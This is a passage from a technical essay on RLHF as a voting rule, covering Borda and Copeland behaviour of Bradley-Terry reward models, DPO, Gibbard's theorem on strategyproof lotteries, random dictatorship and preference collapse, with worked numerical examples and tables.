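Since Borda scores depend on the competitors, the winner can too. If the population is still split 60–40 but the developer draws A and B with probability 45% each and C with 10%, A scores 0.555 and B 0.505, so A wins. A beats B whenever C makes up less than 20% of the competitors, however A and B divide the rest, because B's advantage comes entirely from its comparisons with C.

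The original running example is more stable, since B comes first however often each response appears. The order of A and C still changes. A ranks above C if B makes up more than a third of the competitors, and below C if B makes up less.

Pair selection matters because people disagree in ways that the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent. If the vote shares followed the model exactly, the same scores would fit every pair, and the choice of pairs would affect only how quickly the developer could estimate those scores. When developers decide which models should write the candidate responses, or how many of them, they are in effect choosing a voting rule, though they do not usually think of it that way. Collecting new comparisons from an updated model changes the competitors and perhaps the winner.

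The theorem also requires that every response face the same mix of competitors. Suppose the developer in the running example compares A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The model can match both vote shares exactly because it has two score gaps to adjust. It places B 0.201 above A and 0.619 above C, which implies that 60% of people prefer A to C. In fact only 45% do, so the model ranks A above C even though most people prefer C.

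### Near-duplicate responses

Language models make unbalanced pools likely, because they tend to produce the same answer in many wordings. In the 60–40 population, B wins when the pool has one version each of A, B and C, all equally likely to appear. Adding three paraphrases of A that people like exactly as much as the original lowers C's share of the pool from a third to a sixth, and A wins. Adding one paraphrase of C then raises C's share to two sevenths, and B wins again, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

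Procaccia and colleagues formalize this observation as a requirement called robustness to approximate clones. When someone adds a response very similar to an existing one, the two should get nearly equal scores, and the scores of all the earlier responses should barely change. They prove that the standard fit fails this requirement. Their alternative weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. A dozen paraphrases together then get roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone.

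The weighted fit is provably robust if vote shares change gradually as responses change. An experiment with a single prompt used language models as annotators and compared two datasets, one with added near-duplicates. The duplicates affected a standard reward model much more than a weighted one. Someone still has to choose how to measure the distance between two texts, and the weights depend on that choice. A measure that treats a polite refusal and a rude one as nearly identical will weight them differently from a measure that places them far apart. The weighted fit still follows a Borda rule, but with a deliberately chosen distribution of competitors instead of an accidental one.

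### Majority labels give Copeland's rule

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This replaces every vote share above one half with 100% and every share below it with zero. A response's average win rate is then the fraction of competitors it defeats by majority vote. Ranking responses by the number of these victories is called Copeland's rule.

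In the running example, B has two victories, C has one and A has none, so C moves ahead of A. In the 60–40 example, A has two victories and wins. If a response beats every other response by majority vote, Copeland's rule always ranks it first. The sizes of the majorities no longer affect the ranking. With perfectly consistent majorities, the score gaps would grow without limit unless the developer adds a penalty.

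This requires a majority of the population, which a small panel can only approximate. If each label records the majority opinion of three randomly drawn people, a 60% vote share becomes 64.8% in the data, and B still wins the 60–40 example. Adding two people to each panel raises the share to 68.3%, and A wins. The rule changes gradually from Borda to Copeland as panels grow.

Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. This is consistent with the Borda theorem if "majority" means the majority of the collected labels, since each pair then has only one vote, which is its majority. The population's majority may be different, and with many independent draws per pair the fitted reward again follows the Borda rule.

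### When the scores are not free

Borda's rule always respects unanimity. If everyone prefers y to z, then anyone who prefers z to some competitor also prefers y to it, so y's average is higher. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that this guarantee can fail when the model cannot set each response's score independently. They study linear reward models, which score each response by a weighted sum of its features. Developers can build one by training only the final layer on top of a fixed language model.

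A version of their construction uses two features and three responses, a, b and c, with feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority of people, say 60%, value both features equally, and the others dislike the first feature and do not care about the second. The Bradley-Terry fit to these responses gives the first feature a weight of about 0.27 and the second a weight of zero. The construction then adds a near-copy of each response. The copies of a and b have 0.01 less of the first feature. The copy of c has 0.01 less of the first feature and 0.02 more of the second, so everyone prefers it to c. The new comparisons hardly change the weights, so the model scores the copy of c below c, mainly because it has less of the first feature.

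The same two weights have to serve every comparison. Most of the loss comes from contested pairs that differ widely in the first feature, and one unanimous pair with a tiny difference has little influence. Ge and colleagues prove that the problem affects a broad class of loss functions, not just the Bradley-Terry loss. Training on majority labels does not solve it. The model then follows a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, whenever the features allow such a ranking, but every linear rule that uses only which option the majority prefers in each pair violates unanimity for some population.

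Larger reward models can also reverse a unanimous preference. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) constructs such failures for polynomial reward functions of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. These results show that violations can occur, but not how often. In both proofs, the two responses in the unanimous pair are nearly identical. In the two-feature example, the reversed score gap is only about 0.002, too small to change the policy much even at a tilt strength of 30. Hollender and Kraiczy also note that unanimous agreement becomes unlikely with many raters, and they consider the problem more pressing when a few written principles replace the voters.

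Several remedies exist in theory. Ge and colleagues propose a modified Copeland rule that considers only rankings that the linear model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. From the responses that can come first, it picks the one with the most majority victories, then fills each later place the same way. A computer can do this efficiently by solving a series of small optimization problems, but the rule replaces ordinary training altogether. Ge and colleagues present it as theory and do not claim that it performs better.

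Later proposals stay closer to practice. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss but change the data. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear model respects unanimity if the differences between paired responses point equally often in every direction of the feature space and all have the same length. Real datasets will not meet this condition, though developers could move closer to it by selecting or reweighting pairs. Even in the ideal case, the model may contradict a consistent set of majority preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that can handle incomplete preferences and majority cycles. On synthetic and real data, it produced fewer violations of unanimity and majority consistency than the linear Bradley-Terry fit. It is not yet known whether the algorithm extends to nonlinear reward models or how to run it efficiently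 with many responses.

### Does the result hold for direct preference optimization?

Many developers skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, they train the policy itself on the comparisons. The method reverses the formula for the tilted policy and treats the following quantity as the reward:

r(y) = (1/β) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + constant

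It then minimizes the same Bradley-Terry loss. If the policy can assign any probability to each response, and the data cover all responses as the theorem requires, the same proof applies. In the running example, training would keep the base policy's odds between A and C and multiply B's odds against each of them by 1.5^β.

The Borda order therefore applies to the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), which measures how much training has raised or lowered a response's probability, but not necessarily to the probabilities themselves. If the tilt strength is 1 and the base policy returns A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, the trained policy still returns A about 55% of the time and B only 27%. The same is true of RLHF with a separate reward model, if fine-tuning reaches its exact optimum.

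DPO also does not determine how much probability goes to responses outside the dataset, because its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of responses that appear together in a comparison. A separate reward model does score those responses, though perhaps unreliably. The theorem's other limits apply to both methods. Dong and colleagues extend their analysis of irreconcilable vote shares to DPO, and a policy network, like a reward model, has shared parameters that may prevent it from treating each response separately.

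## Which lotteries could the same voters have produced, and can labels recover them?

With two possible responses, there is only one lottery in which a random person decides. With three, the lottery depends on what the developer asks that person. Under random dictatorship, the developer asks for a favorite, and in the running example A wins with probability 45%, B with 20% and C with 35%. The developer could instead draw two of the three responses at random, show them to a random person, and adopt the one that person prefers. This pair-and-person lottery is closer to RLHF, because each record in a preference dataset comes from such a draw.

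Each of the three pairs comes up a third of the time. A gets 45% of the votes against B and 45% against C, so it wins the lottery with probability (0.45 + 0.45) / 3, or 30%. The same calculation gives 40% for B and 30% for C. These probabilities are proportional to the Borda points of A, B and C (90, 120 and 90). B is the least likely winner under random dictatorship but the most likely here, because the 80 people who don't rank it first all rank it second.

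| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random person names a favorite (random dictatorship) | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Random pair, random person chooses | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Random pair, majority chooses | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Highest Borda score wins | 0% | 100% | 0% |

### From Barberà to "probabilistic Borda"

A developer could also run the pair-and-person lottery without drawing pairs, by drawing one person and adopting their first choice with probability 2/3 and their second with probability 1/3. The probabilities are the same because someone who sees a random pair out of three responses picks their first choice in the two pairs that contain it, and their second choice in the remaining pair.

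Both descriptions go back to Barberà (1979), in *Majority and positional voting in a probabilistic framework*. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Barberà's main result, as restated in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2023), is that any strategyproof rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike is a mixture of two types. In a point-voting scheme, each ballot adds a fixed amount of probability to an option according to its place on that ballot. In a supporting-size scheme, an option gains probability from each competitor according to how many voters prefer it to that competitor. Random dictatorship is a point-voting scheme in which only first places count, the random pair decided by majority vote is a supporting-size scheme, and the pair-and-person lottery is both.

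Brandt and colleagues add that several authors rediscovered the rule, apparently unaware of Barberà's work. *Probabilistic Borda rule voting* (Heckelman, 2003) developed it under that name. *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?* (Procaccia, 2010) gave a version for any system of points. This version draws a voter, then picks an option from that voter's ballot with probability proportional to its points.

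Heckelman lists two drawbacks, and the running example has both. The lottery can elect an option that loses every pairwise vote, and A, which loses every one, still has a 30% chance of winning. The lottery also rewards people for adding options. Suppose someone adds a paraphrase of A that everyone likes as much as the original, and a coin flip settles any comparison between the two. Together, the two versions of A then win 47% of the time, while B falls to 29% and C to 24%. Under random dictatorship, the two versions would share A's 45%. If the developer draws both responses independently from a distribution μ, a response y wins with probability 2 · μ(y) · Borda(y), so how often it appears matters as much as how well people like it.

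### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, worked out the form that every strategyproof lottery must take. Each voter submits a ranking without ties, and a rule turns the rankings into a probability for each option. The rule is strategyproof if a false ranking never gives a voter higher expected utility than the true one, whatever the voter's utilities and the other voters' rankings.

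Gibbard calls a rule unilateral if only one voter, fixed in advance, can affect the outcome, and duple if only two options, fixed in advance, can win. He proves that every strategyproof rule is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple rules. In the running example, random dictatorship mixes 100 unilateral rules, one per person. Majority vote on a random pair mixes three duple rules, one per pair. Each component of the pair-and-person lottery has one person choosing between two responses, so it is both unilateral and duple.

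The proof relies on the fact that when a voter swaps two neighboring options on their ballot, a strategyproof rule can move probability only between those two options, and never towards the one the voter moved down. If the swap could also raise the chance of the voter's favorite, someone who cared about almost nothing else would gain by making it dishonestly.

We can see this in the population where 60% rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. With honest answers, the pair-and-person lottery gives A 40%, B 47% and C 13%. If the whole majority pretends to prefer C to B, A stays at 40%, B falls to 27% and C rises to 33%. The lie moves 20 percentage points from B to C, the liars' true last choice. When the highest Borda score wins outright, the same lie makes A the certain winner, as we saw earlier. A single voter could change that result only in a close race, but strategyproofness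 must hold in close races too.

The rule that picks the top Borda score therefore fails Gibbard's test. No change in the points would fix this, because Gibbard and Satterthwaite had already proved a limit on deterministic rules. Procaccia proves that as the number of options grows, no strategyproof lottery can guarantee an expected Borda score much above half of the highest one, and a uniformly random pick already achieves half. That bound is for the worst case, and in the running example the pair-and-person lottery has an expected score of 102 points, compared with B's 120.

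### Why random dictatorship stands out

In the 60–40 population, everyone prefers B to C, but the pair-and-person lottery elects C 13% of the time because the draw sometimes offers only A and C. Random dictatorship never elects C, since nobody puts it first. A corollary in Gibbard's paper, credited to Hugo Sonnenschein, shows that with at least three options, any strategyproof rule that never elects an option everyone ranks below the same alternative must be a mixture of dictatorships. The only such mixture that treats all voters equally gives each voter the same chance of being the dictator.

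A duple rule cannot be part of the mixture, because everyone might prefer some third option to both of its possible winners. A unilateral rule must always choose its one voter's favorite, because everyone else might share that voter's ranking, and their ballots cannot change its outcome.

Brandt and colleagues prove that allowing a small chance of error still leaves few alternatives to random dictatorship. Suppose a strategyproof rule for three options gives at most 10% probability to any option that everyone ranks below another. The rule must then be equivalent to running random dictatorship with probability at least 70% and some other strategyproof rule the rest of the time.

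They also point out that random dictatorship leaves no room for compromise, since an option that is everybody's second choice never wins. Other strategyproof rules do better for compromises, though not by much. With m options, no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than a 2/m chance to an option that wins all its pairwise votes, which is 2% with 100 options. Picking two options at random and choosing between them by majority vote reaches this limit, which is why B has 67% in the table.

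Even before the draw, everyone may prefer an alternative to random dictatorship. Suppose that the 45 people who favor A and the 35 who favor C value their favorite at 1, B at 0.8 and their last choice at 0. Random dictatorship gives the 45 an expected value of 0.61 and the 35 an expected value of 0.51. Choosing B for certain would give both groups 0.8 and the remaining 20 people their favorite. Gibbard proves that with three or more options, only a fixed dictatorship is strategyproof and never produces a lottery that everyone would exchange for another.

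Gibbard took this as bad news and called such mixtures "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide. Brandt and colleagues, however, consider random dictatorship highly fair when every voter has an equal chance of being picked, and they note that people use it to allocate private goods.

Two of Gibbard's assumptions fit language models poorly. First, his voters are never indifferent, but a pool of model responses may contain many near-duplicates that people have no preference between. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of random dictatorship to ballots with ties is both efficient and strategyproof, even under a much weaker form of strategyproofness. Second, his voters submit whole rankings, while a labeler answers one comparison. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) covers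 a more general setting in which each participant has any finite list of possible actions. The pair-and-person lottery doesn't need a general theorem, because answering honestly is in a labeler's interest for the same reason as under the random-labeler protocol.

### Vote shares do not determine first choices

A developer with enough labels can easily run the pair-and-person lottery. If every pair of responses appears equally often in the data for a prompt, the developer can draw one record at random and adopt the response its labeler preferred. Random dictatorship requires each person's favorite response, which no single record contains, and in general the developer cannot work out the favorites even from all the records combined.

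Suppose that half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Each response then wins half the votes against each of the others. The same is true of a population spread evenly over all six rankings. But random dictatorship elects each response a third of the time in the evenly spread population and never elects B in the divided one, because nobody there ranks B first.

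| Population | A over B | A over C | B over C | Random dictatorship (A / B / C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, B, C; half C, B, A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% / 0% / 50% |
| All six rankings equally common | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| Running example | 45% | 45% | 65% | 45% / 20% / 35% |
| 10 people A, B, C; 35 people A, C, B; 55 people B, C, A | 45% | 45% | 65% | 45% / 55% / 0% |

Larger datasets and better algorithms can't recover the lottery. If each comparison goes to a new random person, the chance that the next record favors A over B is the chance that the developer picks that pair, multiplied by the vote share. Both numbers are the same in the two evenly matched populations, and the records are independent, so every possible dataset is equally likely to come from either. An algorithm that sees only the dataset must behave the same way in both, although the right probability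 for B is zero in one and a third in the other. The best it can do is give B a probability of one sixth, which is wrong by about 17 percentage points either way.

Every vote is tied in the populations in the first two rows, but the problem also arises without ties. The last row has the same vote shares as the running example, so it leads to the same fitted reward model. But C, the favorite of 35 people in the running example, is nobody's favorite in the last row, and B's share of first places is 55% instead of 20%. A response's share of first places can't exceed its vote share against any competitor, because anyone who puts it first also prefers it to each competitor. Only 55% of people prefer B to A, so at most 55% can have B as their favorite. With these vote shares, B's share of first places can be anywhere between 20% and 55%.

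Halpern and colleagues note that most of the methods in their survey take only the pairwise vote shares as input. None of those methods, including the ones that aim at a maximal lottery, can reproduce random dictatorship for every population. Gölz and colleagues describe the same obstacle in the data. If users are unlabeled and may give only one comparison each, there is no way to sort them into groups and estimate what each group wants.

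*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* finds in its formal analysis that random dictatorship arises from anonymous RLHF in a limiting case, where answers become deterministic and each person's share of the labeling is the same for every query. This is consistent with the previous point because the decisions its models make at deployment have two options each, and with two options the vote share is enough to determine the random dictatorship lottery.

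Assumptions about people can also supply the missing information. If we assume in the running example that B is a middle position that nobody ranks last, everyone who prefers A to B has A as their favorite, and everyone who prefers C to B has C. The vote shares then give first-place shares of 45% for A and 35% for C, which leaves 20% for B, as in the original lottery. But we cannot check this assumption from the labels, because the population in the last row of the table produces the same labels even though 35 of its people rank B last.

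### What linked answers add

With three responses, a developer can recover the random-dictatorship lottery if each person answers two comparisons and the developer keeps each person's answers together. When randomly chosen people compare A with B and A with C, the fraction who choose A both times is the fraction who rank A first. Repeating this for B and for C gives the whole lottery. This assumes only that the people are a random sample and that each person's answers follow a consistent ranking.

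Linking each voter's answers on A against B and B against C also distinguishes the two populations with tied votes. In the divided population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, but only a third of them do in the evenly spread one.

With three responses, asking each person to pick the best of the three recovers the lottery even more directly. The fractions of people who choose A, B and C are the lottery, and nobody has to answer more than once. But these answers leave out information that comparisons contain. If the 45 people who favor A ranked C second instead of B, the best-of-three answers would not change, although C would now beat B by 80 to 20 and have the highest Borda score.

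Neither method is enough for four responses without further assumptions. Suppose that in one population, a third of people put A first, half put it third and a sixth put it last. In another, a sixth put A first, half put it second and a third put it last. In both, B, C and D are in random order around A. Random dictatorship elects A twice as often in the first population as in the second, yet any two linked comparisons have the same distribution of answers in both. Best-of-three questions fail as well, because choosing A from A, B and C means preferring A to B and A to C. Without further assumptions, the developer would have to let people choose from all four responses, or ask each person enough questions to find their favorite.

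Published results recover more from labels by restricting the form of people's preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe two papers, one by Chidambaram and colleagues and one by Ge and colleagues (not their paper on unanimity), in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and a person's type is their set of weights. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that people choose with Bradley-Terry noise, while Ge and colleagues assume that they always choose the response with the higher utility. In both models, one comparison per person is not enough to choose between responses on egalitarian grounds, but two per person can identify the whole distribution of types under what the survey calls mild structural conditions. With that distribution, a developer could calculate how many people favor each response and optimize any measure of welfare.

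In these models, one answer from each person is not enough to tell what divides the population. Suppose that for every person there is another with exactly opposite weights. Every vote share is then 50%, whether the population is divided over length, caution or both. A second answer from the same person shows which preferences go together. If people who chose the longer response in one comparison also tend to choose the longer one in another, length is part of the division.

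When choices are noisy, one answer per person also cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one split into two equally large, strongly opposed camps. Asking the same people again could separate the two cases, because members of a camp would mostly repeat their first answer, while indifferent people would change theirs half the time. This works only if the second answer is a fresh judgment, because indifferent people who remember their first answer and repeat it for consistency would look like members of a camp.

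For best-of-three questions, Halpern and colleagues cite Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, who assume that hidden utilities determine people's choices. In that model, asking people to choose from triples instead of pairs gives essentially complete identification, again under structural conditions. All these results describe what a developer could learn with unlimited data from people who fit the model. They don't establish how many people it would take or whether real preferences over text meet the conditions.

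Some existing datasets already have the necessary links between one person's answers. Each InstructGPT ranking includes the labeler's favorite among the responses shown. PRISM has many comparisons from each person, but mostly on prompts that person wrote. Combining those comparisons requires an assumption about how a person's preference on one prompt carries over to another, such as a fixed set of weights for each person.

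The links between annotators and their answers help only if the training method uses them, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not. It adds up a separate term for every comparison, and no term depends on who gave the answer or on what else that person said. If a developer shuffled the names attached to the answers, the loss would not change.

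## Does the deployed model still act as a lottery?

The reward model is fixed once training ends, but the policy still samples its responses. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model can have good properties as a voting rule that the policy lacks. How closely the policy's probabilities resemble the voters' preferences also depends on the tilt strength and the policy before fine-tuning.

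### Two responses

Suppose 60% of people prefer one of two responses. The fitted reward model scores that response ln 1.5 higher than the other, so fine-tuning multiplies its starting odds by 1.5^β. The table shows how often the resulting policy returns the majority's response and the minority's.

| Tilt strength β | Starting policy 50/50 | Starting policy 20/80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60/40 | 27/73 |
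| 2 | 69/31 | 36/64 |
| 5 | 88/12 | 65/35 |
| 10 | 98/2 | 94/6 |
| Always the top-scoring response | 100/0 | 100/0 |

The same votes and reward model can produce a deployed model that acts as a lottery or one that follows majority rule. With an even starting policy and a tilt strength of 1, the model reproduces the 60–40 split. It then behaves like the random-labeler protocol, although nobody draws a labeler when a user sends a prompt. At a tilt strength of 10, the minority's response appears about once in 59 requests. A model that always returns the top-scoring response follows majority rule.

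The starting policy can outweigh the votes. If it returns the majority's response only 20% of the time, a tilt strength of 1 raises that to just 27%. A tilt strength of about 4.4 would give 60/40, but the required value depends on both the vote share and the starting odds, so no single setting works for every prompt. If the starting policy already matches the population's 60/40 split, the same opinions are counted twice, and a tilt strength of 1 produces 69/31.

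Developers can sharpen the probabilities again at deployment by lowering the sampling temperature. If the model answers with a single word, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds and turns a 60/40 split into 69/31, while a temperature of zero always picks the more likely word. In longer responses, the software applies the temperature to each word or word fragment in turn, so the effect on the whole response is harder to predict.

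### Three responses

In the running example, A and C have equal fitted scores, and B's score is 0.405 higher. With an even starting policy, the model's probabilities compare with the earlier lotteries as follows.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Pair-and-person lottery | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Policy, tilt strength 1 | 29% | 43% | 29% |
| Policy, tilt strength 10 | 2% | 97% | 2% |

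No tilt strength makes this policy match random dictatorship. A and C always get the same probability because their scores are equal, and any positive tilt favors B, the least common first choice. An uneven starting policy could produce the right probabilities by luck. For instance, one that returned A, B and C about 48%, 14% and 38% of the time would return them about 45%, 20% and 35% of the time at a tilt strength of 1. But the developer could not identify that starting policy from the labels, since other populations with the same vote shares have different first choices.

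At a tilt strength of 1, the policy comes close to the pair-and-person lottery, but this is partly because there are so few responses. With 100 equally likely responses, each one appears in only 2% of the pairs, so the pair-and-person lottery can give it at most a 2% chance, a limit that does not apply to the policy.

### Where the lottery survives on average

Zachary Wojtowicz, Michelle Si, Finale Doshi-Velez and Ariel Procaccia prove a more exact equivalence in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. In their model, each query z offers two responses, and a list of numerical features describes each response. The vector α_z is the difference between the two lists. Each person n has a vector of weights θ_n, and the product α_z · θ_n is what this person gains from getting the first response instead of the second. A model with parameters θ returns the first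 response with probability σ(α_z · θ). Its impact is

ψ(θ) = E_z[ α_z · (σ(α_z · θ) − 1/2) ]

where E_z is the average over the queries that users send. The impact measures how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin flip between the two responses would. Person n's expected welfare, again compared with coin flips, is θ_n · ψ(θ). If two models have the same impact, each person therefore expects the same welfare from both.

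Proposition 4 concerns a model that a developer trains on everyone's labels without using the labelers' names. Let μ_z be the fraction of labels that favor the first response to query z. At the minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero:

E_z[ (μ_z − σ(α_z · θ̂)) · α_z ] = 0

Here θ̂ stands for the fitted parameters. Rearranging gives

ψ(θ̂) = E_z[ (μ_z − 1/2) · α_z ]

The right-hand side is the impact of the random-labeler protocol, which returns the first response with probability μ_z. The trained model therefore gives every person the same expected welfare as the protocol if both receive the same mix of queries. The proof uses the same zero-gradient condition as the Borda theorem, but applies it to features instead of individual responses.

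We can check this in the running example by letting the three pairs appear equally often.

| | Random-labeler protocol | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Returns A when the choice is A or B | 45% | 40% |
| Returns A when the choice is A or C | 45% | 50% |
| Returns B when the choice is B or C | 65% | 60% |
| Returns A, B, C over all queries | 30%, 40%, 30% | 30%, 40%, 30% |

The model's five-point errors on individual queries cancel out, so both methods return each response equally often overall. Anyone who values a response the same regardless of the alternative will therefore expect the same utility under both methods.

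People may not get the response they prefer equally often under the protocol and the fitted model. The 45 people who rank the responses A, B, C get the one they prefer from the pair 51.7% of the time under the protocol and 50% under the model. The model offsets this by giving them A more often when the alternative is C, their last choice.

### From random labelers to a random dictator

Corollary 1 covers the limiting case in which the trained model has the same impact as a random dictatorship. This case requires that labelers always choose the response they prefer and that each person's share of the labels be the same for every query. Since the dictator decides only two-option queries, the result in the running example is 30/40/30, not 45/20/35.

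The assumption about labeling shares does not hold for datasets in which people mostly judge answers to their own prompts, such as PRISM and Community Alignment. If one group labels most of the medical prompts and another most of the political ones, each query has its own lottery with its own weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this voting by issues, because each query is settled by a separate vote.

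Theorem 3 concerns whether a single model could replace the literal lottery, which draws one of many personal models at random. The set of feasible impacts is convex, so the average impact of the personal models is also feasible. If this average lies in the interior of the set, a single parameter setting produces it exactly. If it lies on the boundary, a model can approach it but never reach it. For instance, if everyone agrees on every query, the model would need infinite score gaps to reach probabilities of 100%.

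The single model and the literal lottery still behave differently. If the developer draws one person for the whole deployment, that person's preferences decide every query, whereas the single model makes a new random choice for each query. The theorem shows only that people's expected welfare before any draw is the same under both.

### How well do the conditions fit a chatbot?

Ordinary fine-tuning gives a language model a policy over all possible responses, not just two options, so Proposition 4 does not apply. A developer could create two-option queries by drawing two candidate responses from the distribution that supplied the training pairs and choosing between them at random with the fitted probabilities.

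The result also requires that the model's features capture everything people care about. The earlier model with a single score for "takes a side" doesn't meet this requirement. It predicts 55% on every prompt, when the true vote shares are 80% on half of them and 30% on the rest. Its overall average matches the protocol's, so someone who always wants a response that takes a side is equally well off under both. But the vote shares can differ only if some people want a side taken on the first kind of prompt and not on the second. These people get what they want 75% of the time under the protocol and only 50% of the time under the model.

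Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether people's utilities were linear in the chosen features by adding the square of each feature to the model. On kidney allocation data, this raised accuracy on held-out choices from 87.8% to 89.1%. On the other three datasets, the larger models mostly overfit or gave mixed results. Acting on the linear utilities when the quadratic ones were correct would have reduced total welfare by at most 4%. This is good evidence against one kind of nonlinearity, but both models would miss anything that the original features leave out.

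The averages also stop matching if users' queries differ from those in training. Suppose that in the running example users only choose between A and B. The fitted model returns A 40% of the time, although 45% of people prefer it. In the full mix of queries, the model made up for this by choosing A over C five percentage points more often than people do, but users no longer face that comparison. Labeled prompts are unlikely to follow the same distribution as a deployed model's traffic, so developers can expect some mismatch.

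### What survives a stronger tilt?

The result applies to a model that samples with exactly the fitted probabilities. A very strong tilt makes the model choose the higher-scoring response almost every time. In the running example, it would return B in both pairs containing B and choose between A and C by a coin flip, because their scores are equal. Over all queries, A, B and C would then appear 17%, 67% and 17% of the time, instead of 30%, 40% and 30%. These frequencies still follow the order of the scores but no longer match those of the random-labeler protocol.

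Wojtowicz and colleagues show that sharpening raises a person's expected welfare if their preferences mostly agree with the model's scores, especially on queries that matter to them, and lowers it if they mostly disagree. They also prove that a planner who knew everyone's utilities could maximize total welfare by always returning the response with the higher average utility. For such a planner, randomizing would lower total welfare. But a developer who has only vote shares doesn't know those averages, and strong sharpening may make the model reliably return the response with the lower average utility.

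A stronger tilt can also give people a reason to lie. Otherwise, if labelers answer without noise, honesty is their best policy. A false answer to one query changes the right-hand side of the equation for ψ(θ̂) only through that query, and it shifts probability towards the response the liar likes less. The false answer also affects the model's predictions for other queries, but those effects cancel in the average.

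A strong tilt eliminates this cancellation. An example is the population in which 60% rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The majority value A at 1, B at 0.3 and C at 0, and all three pairs appear equally often.

| Majority's answers about B and C | Their expected value, fitted probabilities | Their expected value, very strong tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| All claim to prefer C | 0.48 | 0.67 |

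If the model samples at the fitted probabilities, the lie leaves the majority worse off by 0.06. Under a very strong tilt, the majority gains from the lie because it moves A into first place, as it does under the Borda count. A single labeler could have the same incentive in a close race.

Sharpening does not have to create this incentive. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that voting by issues is strategyproof whenever an additional vote for a response never lowers its probability on that query. A system that stored the vote share for each query and turned a 60% share into a 98% probability would still reward honest answers, as would majority rule. Gibbard's theorem does not rule this out, because the model here allows only preferences that are linear in the features. The incentive comes from sharpening a single reward model in which an answer about B and C also changes the choice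 between A and B. But stored votes would not help with new queries, which developers train reward models to handle.

Even without a strong tilt, honest labeling is no longer optimal if people's choices are noisy. A labeler who would honestly choose a response 70% of the time can gain influence by choosing it every time. The difference between the trained model and the random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as choice precision rises, but it shrinks slowly if people are nearly indifferent on some queries.

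### How much welfare would the lottery cost?

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated each participant's weights from their answers in four datasets, then calculated the results different rules would produce. They did not fine-tune a language model. In one dataset, participants choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In another, 19 people connected with a food-rescue program choose where donations should go. The third, Moral Machine, contains trolley problems, in which participants choose which of two groups to save. The fourth, Community Alignment, provided the judgments of 2,387 annotators on AI responses, each described by 15 features.

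The welfare loss in the table compares a random dictatorship, in which everyone has the same chance of deciding, with the rule that maximizes total welfare. Flipping a coin on every query would give a loss of 100%. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a query, so a margin of 0.60 means a typical split of 80 to 20. The last column shows how often the estimated weights predicted a participant's held-out choices.

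| Dataset | Welfare loss | Majority margin | Accuracy on held-out choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food rescue | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The loss from the lottery is smaller where majorities are larger, since a randomly drawn person is then more likely to agree with most others. Four datasets are too few to establish a general relationship, and the same paper proves that in the worst case the loss can come arbitrarily close to the whole gain. The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable. The average log loss of its predictions was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50% every time, so the estimated weights may not describe those participants well.

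On Community Alignment, all three main rules compared (the welfare maximum, pooled training and random dictatorship) left some people worse off than coin flips would have. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare removed the worst losses, but the higher the minimum, the more average welfare fell.

In all four datasets, when choice precision was high, welfare varied least across people under random dictatorship. Pooled training had the second-lowest variation, but it was much higher. Corollary 1 implies that the two methods should coincide at high precision if everyone's share of the labels is the same on each query. Uneven labeling could explain the difference, though the paper doesn't test this.

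### Preference collapse

Few developers would choose a tilt strength of 1 and an even starting policy, so minority responses may appear much less often than their vote shares would suggest. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case preference collapse, in which a model practically ignores minority preferences. In their example, 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. A reward model that fits this split perfectly gives the majority's response a slightly higher score, and maximizing expected reward with no penalty then gives that response a probability of 100%.

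The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevents this, but makes the result depend on that policy. If the starting policy almost never returns a particular response, the policy fine-tuned at a tilt strength of 1 will hardly ever return it either, whatever its vote share. Xiao and colleagues show that a broad class of alternative penalties has the same problem. Stopping training early can reduce the bias but can't remove it, because the optimum is biased.

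They then look for a penalty that would make the policy's probabilities match the reward model:

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ_z exp(r(z))

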